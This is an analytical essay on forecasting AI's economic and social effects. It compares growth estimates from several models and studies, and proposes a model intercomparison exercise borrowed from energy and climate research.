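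Forecasters of AI benchmarks seem to have improved since 2021. That year, forecasters hired by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% a year later, and it was 50%. The errors for 2025 in Epoch AI's comparison were much smaller. Forecasters may have learned to expect steep trends to continue, which will make them more accurate only while those trends last.

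Accuracy on short-run questions hasn't helped identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters had similar views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

### Testing a model before advanced AI arrives

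All of the methods above work only if the past resembles the future in relevant ways. In almost every year for which there are data on life expectancy, AI was too weak or too little used to affect it. A model in which advanced AI adds one year to life expectancy therefore fits the record as well as one in which it adds 20. A hindcast can test a model's baseline but provides little test of its response function.

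Sarma and colleagues recommend that people outside the AI companies stress-test influential models and keep comparing their predictions with events. That would help, but conditions attached to a forecast can make the comparison harder. AI Futures Project now forecasts when milestones will arrive if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows AI development and a forecast date passes without the milestone being reached, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong. Expert panels have a similar problem when they make forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. At most one scenario will match the world of 2030, so forecasts for the other two can't be scored.

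Forecasters can test several parts of a joint forecast early. They can check capability forecasts within months, and they can measure diffusion each year using revenue and the share of working hours in which people use AI. They can also soon test some of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts, such as those for American cybercrime losses in 2026. The FBI will presumably publish the total in 2027.

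Forecasters can also test the steps between a capability and an outcome. AI should raise the share of drugs that pass phase 2 trials years before it affects life expectancy. Suppose the usual rate is 29% and a forecaster expects 50% for drugs that AI helped to choose. If the true rate for these drugs were still 29%, ten or more out of 20 would pass about one time in 25, and 50 or more out of 100 would almost never pass. If the rate stays at 29%, the forecaster can lower the expected health gain in the 2030s without waiting for the death rates of 2050.

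Economists can test a response function before national totals change by comparing industries and countries that adopt AI early with those that adopt it late. However, early adopters differ from late adopters in other ways. Gains in one industry also don't show what happens when most industries automate at once, so these comparisons are better for testing small effects than the explosive growth in models such as GATE.

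Forecasts about institutions have fewer intermediate steps to check, but they can be tested in many countries. Suppose that AI-assisted surveillance doubled the yearly risk of a coup or takeover from 2% to 4% (invented numbers). Nobody would notice the change in a single country for decades, but across 100 countries the expected number of coups or takeovers over five years would rise from 10 to 20, an increase that chance could not easily explain. Researchers would still have to work out whether the cause was AI or war, inflation or something else that changed in the same period.

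## Comparing models that cover different trends

Until forecasters can check most models of AI's effects against events, they can compare them with each other. They first have to express the results in the same terms, which even careful economists find hard. For example, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected in 2025 that AI would make US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would otherwise be. Economist Tom Cunningham's table *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists this as 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year. Karger and colleagues describe the same projections as adding less than 0.04 points a year in the long run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), places a 2025 Penn Wharton study among estimates of roughly 1.5 points a year.

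### Putting growth estimates on one basis

A gain in the level of GDP converts into extra yearly growth like this:

*extra growth per year = (1 + gain)^(1/years) − 1*

A 1.5% gain after ten years works out to 1.015^(1/10) − 1, or 0.15% a year, so Cunningham's figure is right for the first decade. Karger and colleagues' figure is right for a later period, because growth in Penn Wharton's projection speeds up while businesses adopt AI and then falls back almost to its old trend. GDP is 3.7% higher by 2075, an average of 0.07 points a year over the 50 years, and the lasting boost to growth is 0.04 points. Korinek and colleagues' figure of 1.5 points is harder to explain. If they mean the same study, they may have read a 1.5% gain after ten years as 1.5 points of extra growth every year, which would make GDP 16% higher after ten years.

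Estimates also measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year refers to *total factor productivity*, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so GDP eventually rises by more. A common rule of thumb estimates the GDP gain by dividing the productivity gain by labour's share of income, about 0.6, which turns Acemoglu's 0.07 into about 0.1. In 2024, OECD economists estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points in total factor productivity, which converts to 0.4 to 1.0. A 2025 OECD paper puts the effect on output per worker at 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries with many exposed jobs, so the rule seems to work tolerably well.

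Karger and colleagues asked economists about total growth, so the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% a year for 2025 to 2029 can't be compared directly with Penn Wharton's 0.15 points. We could estimate AI's contribution by subtracting other forecasters' growth rates. Eight of the nine outside forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, leaving about 0.5 points for AI. Subtracting the ninth, the White House budget office's 2.8%, would suggest that AI slows growth. The outside forecasts may also include some growth from AI. According to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*, the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to productivity growth. Subtracting the economists' forecast for slow AI progress from their forecast for rapid progress gives 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3 points, though AI contributes something in the slow scenario too.

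Korinek and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each of their scenarios with an economy that has no AI. They work with the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Compared with the economy without AI, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. If the gap opens over the four years from 2026, AI adds an average of 0.4, 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points a year to growth, respectively. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so the yearly effect starts below these averages and ends above them. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% in 2030.

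| Estimate | Published as | Points of yearly growth from AI | AI assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | About 0.1 | Early chatbots and computer vision, used in 4.6% of the economy |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 | Generative AI, with 40% of labour income exposed |
| OECD (2025) | Output per worker growing 0.4 to 1.3 points faster | 0.4 to 1.3 | AI that helps with tasks rated as exposed to it |
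| Karger and colleagues, economists overall | Total growth of 2.5% | About 0.5 | Each economist's own expectations |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | Total growth of 3.3% | About 1.3 | Beats people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues | GDP 1.6% to 32% higher in 2030 | 0.4 to 7 | Mental work only, with almost half of it done by AI in the extreme case |
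| *GATE*, default settings | Total world growth of 23% in 2027 | Up to 23, for one year | Eventually able to do every task |

Almost all of GATE's growth counts as growth from AI, because the model leaves out productivity growth from other sources.

Different assumptions about AI capability explain part of the spread in estimates. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and the OECD consider AI tools much like those of the past few years, and none of their estimates exceeds 1.3 points. The estimates of 7 and 23 points require much more capable AI. But the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey also considered very capable AI and expected only about 1.3 points. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario assumes less capable AI, which does no physical work, but projects more than five times as much growth.

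Diffusion seems to explain more of the difference than bottlenecks between tasks do. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, while the median economist in the survey expects people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours even if progress is rapid. Bottlenecks can't be the main cause, at least for the two simulation models, because Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 and GATE uses a similar value, about 0.6. The low estimates also differ from one another about tenfold, although they assume similar technology.

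Two surveys of the American public show how much a growth forecast can depend on the method. When Karger and colleagues asked people directly about economic growth from 2025 to 2029, the median answer was 2.4% a year, about the recent rate. Korinek and colleagues instead asked 10,980 adults when AI will be able to do various tasks, how widely people will use it and how much it will help. They then put the median answers into their model, which projected GDP about 8% higher by 2030, or roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year. The samples and dates differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. People may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they may doubt that the economy responds as the model does.

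Even a perfect comparison of growth rates could miss the most important differences between forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several well-known predictions into growth scenarios, from Acemoglu's modest gain to the 30% a year suggested by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. One of its five scenarios is human extinction. The paper quotes Yudkowsky as expecting growth of 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. His growth forecast up to that point would fall between those of the economists and GATE.

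### What each approach covers

The next table compares what the main approaches calculate and which inputs they need. It adds three models that cover parts of society missing from the growth estimates. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024) divides the world into 17 regions and simulates how growth and inequality would change if automation became ten times faster. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* estimates how an AI boom would affect the federal budget, including through changes in deaths, work and defence spending. Rennert and colleagues' forecasts for pricing carbon have no AI variable, but they are the most complete example of sampling whole futures.

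| Approach | Calculated inside | Fed in | Do outcomes affect AI progress? | Probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity and output | Exposed tasks, adoption, cost savings | No | No |
| Korinek and colleagues | Output, wages, unemployment | AI's reach, use and gain per task | No | No |
| *GATE* | AI capability, automation, investment, output | Labour supply, other technology | Yes, through investment | No |
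| *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* | Growth and inequality by region | Speed of automation | No | No |
| Brookings | Federal deficits and debt | Size and type of AI boom | No | No |
| International Futures (2017) | Population, health, economy, government | AI scores, which affect nothing else | No | No |
| Rennert and colleagues | Population, growth, emissions | Expert ranges | No AI variable | Yes, for combinations |
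| Expert panels | Nothing by formula | AI progress to 2030 | Only in respondents' reasoning | Yes, mostly one outcome at a time |

No approach in the table both includes AI and gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes. GATE is the only one whose equations let society influence AI progress, and it represents society only through output and investment.

A model that forecasts more outcomes can still depend on a single assumption that someone else supplied. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which US productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. If employment stays full, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%. GDP will probably exceed $40 trillion by then, so the deficit would be over $1 trillion smaller in that year. Penn Wharton's very preliminary estimate is that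 AI will reduce deficits by $400 billion over the whole decade to 2035. Much of the gap between the two results comes from assuming 0.7 points of extra growth in the Axios scenario and about 0.15 in Penn Wharton's, rather than from a disagreement about public finance.

### Running several models on the same inputs

Energy researchers had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when their models disagreed about how much an oil shortage would hurt the economy. In 1976 they set up the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University, where teams run different models on agreed assumptions and report the same outputs, a method called *model intercomparison*. The first study traced much of the disagreement to one parameter, the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else. If energy makes up 5% of an economy's costs and the energy supply halves, the standard formula gives a 5% fall in output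 at an elasticity of 0.5 and a 31% fall at 0.1. The teams could then debate the evidence for that parameter instead of arguing about whole models.

Later studies changed one assumption at a time. In the Forum's 27th study, published in 2014, teams used 18 models to calculate the cost of meeting climate targets with every technology available. They then repeated the calculation without carbon capture, without new nuclear plants, or with limits on other energy sources. The models produced different total costs, but losing carbon capture or bioenergy generally made the strictest targets much more expensive. Teams can therefore learn from models whose exact figures they don't trust.

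Climate researchers also share a set of inputs, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. These are five scenarios for this century, such as a world of rival regions or one that grows fast on fossil fuels. For each scenario, demographers projected population and education in every country, and economists projected GDP. Six teams then calculated energy use and emissions. None of their models could meet the strictest climate target studied in the scenario of rival regions, although most could in other scenarios. The teams all used the same population figures, so their agreement isn't evidence that those figures are right.

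Shared inputs also go out of date. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites both the Pathways' original 2017 growth projections and a 2023 paper by Johannes Koch and Marian Leimbach on major changes in their key drivers. A shared path for AI capability would probably need revising every few months.

An intercomparison for AI could fix three inputs for each year to 2050: the share of today's work that AI is able to do, the share of that work for which people use it, and population. Every team would report GDP, labour force participation, life expectancy and a democracy score, or leave a blank where its model has no answer. The teams would then do five runs:

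1. AI stays as it was in 2025.
2. Each team uses its own assumptions.
3. Everyone uses the same path of AI capability.
4. Everyone also uses the same path of diffusion.
5. Each team repeats the fourth run several times, switching off a different link each time, such as the one from health to productivity.

Expert panels could take part by answering questions about the same paths. GATE would need some changes because it calculates capability itself, and fixing capability in advance would switch off the loop that makes the model interesting. Its second run would therefore matter as much as its third.

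Suppose two models calculate AI's effect by multiplying the share of work AI can do, the share of that work people use it for, and the cost saving.

| | AI can do | People use it for | Saving | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Model B | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% |

The 16-fold gap between the models is the product of a fourfold difference in assumed capability, a 1.6-fold difference in use and a 2.5-fold difference in savings. In percentage points, the effect of the capability assumption depends on which model is changed. Giving model A the capability assumed in model B raises its result by three points, from 1% to 4%, while the reverse change lowers model B's result by 12 points, from 16% to 4%. Researchers should make each change in both directions, or report ratios.

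Nobody appears to have completed an exercise like this for AI, but some have tried parts of it. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, modelled growth both with AI tools that assist people and with AI agents that work on their own and can copy themselves. This varied the kind of AI but used only one team's economic assumptions. The *Conference Report* from Threshold 2030, an event on the economic effects of AI, comes closer. Five groups of attendees drew diagrams of how AI would affect outcomes such as productivity and inequality, then made numerical forecasts for 2030 under a shared AI scenario. But each group designed its own model and picked its own measurements, such as the length of clinical trials, so the groups were not all answering the same question. When members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered some of Karger and colleagues' questions, the two surveys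 did have common outputs and scenarios.

Sarma and colleagues found much the same gap in their 2026 review of AGI forecasting. Small teams or individuals build the influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. They call for independent replication, competing models with different structures, and a public record of the assumptions in each model. The public record would take little effort, and an intercomparison couldn't start without it.

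Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of forecasts of AI's economic impact as "low", compared with "high" for trends in computing power. Robustness here means that different sources agree, not that the forecasts will come true. They also find no model with tested parameters linking AI capability to changes in society. Even the effect of better coding AI on programmers' productivity is uncertain. In a METR trial that they cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but the programmers' mistake suggests that users' own estimates of these effects may be unreliable.

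The review isn't a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of its text, which people then checked and revised. Its priorities for modelling diffusion cover the economy but not life expectancy or democratic institutions.

### Whether more trends make a better forecast

Adding trends can improve a forecast by exposing contradictions. Suppose one team forecasts GDP growth of 3% a year directly, while another forecasts growth in hours worked and output per hour that together imply 4%, so the two forecasts can't both be right. If each method has a typical error of one percentage point and the errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 0.7 points. But this gain depends on having an accounting rule like the one that links GDP to hours worked and output per hour, and most pairs of trends have no such rule.

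Errors also compound when a forecast multiplies several estimates. If it multiplies four, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3 when the errors are unrelated. If the errors all go in the same direction, as they might when one optimistic team chooses every number, the factor is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

Each extra link needs at least one parameter, and estimating it from limited data adds error too. For a simple statistical model with *k* parameters and *n* observations, the expected squared error of a forecast is roughly

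*s² × (1 + k/n)*

where *s²* is the variation that the model can't explain. With 50 years of data, going from 5 parameters to 20 raises the term in brackets from 1.1 to 1.4. The larger model forecasts better only if it reduces the unexplained variation by more than a fifth. For links that involve AI, there are only a few years of relevant data, so modellers mostly choose these parameters by judgement.

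Simple models have often forecast more accurately than complex ones. In 1972 the economist Charles Nelson compared a large model of the US economy, built by the Federal Reserve and two universities, with equations that predicted each variable only from its own past values. The simple equations generally forecast better on new data. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers in 2015 and found that none gave good evidence that complexity improves accuracy. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, complexity raised errors by 27% on average. Both men had long argued for simple methods, and they counted a method as simple if its users could understand it, so their classification depended partly on judgement.

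Complex models have done better in more recent competitions. In the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series of business and economic data, the winner combined a standard smoothing method with a neural network, though all six entries that relied purely on machine learning did worse than an average of three simple methods. Two years later, entrants in the M5 competition forecast sales at Walmart, and the best machine learning entries beat the simple methods by more than 20%. These models could learn from more than five years of daily sales of about 3,000 products in ten stores. Forecasters of AI's effects on society have data from only one world and hardly any history, so their conditions are much closer to those in which simple models have won.

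Combining models is often safer than choosing one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, dozens of American teams submitted weekly forecasts of deaths in a common format. A third of the models that researchers later evaluated did no better than assuming no change, but the combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any single team's. Those teams could check their forecasts against the death count within weeks, while long-range AI forecasts take much longer to check. Combining long-range AI models would limit the effect of one team's odd assumption, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that all the teams made.

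None of this evidence is about forecasts 25 years ahead, and a simple trend can't answer every question. Extending the past trend in life expectancy, for example, can't show what would happen if AI cured cancer. A forecaster who needs to know that has to include the link between AI and death rates, however poor the data. In other cases, forecasters can switch off links one at a time to see which are worth keeping. The Brookings model includes deaths, work and defence spending, but the assumed rate of GDP growth has by far the largest effect on the deficit. Someone who only wants to forecast the deficit could probably keep the other links simple and spend the time on growth, though a forecast of the number of pensioners would still need to include deaths.
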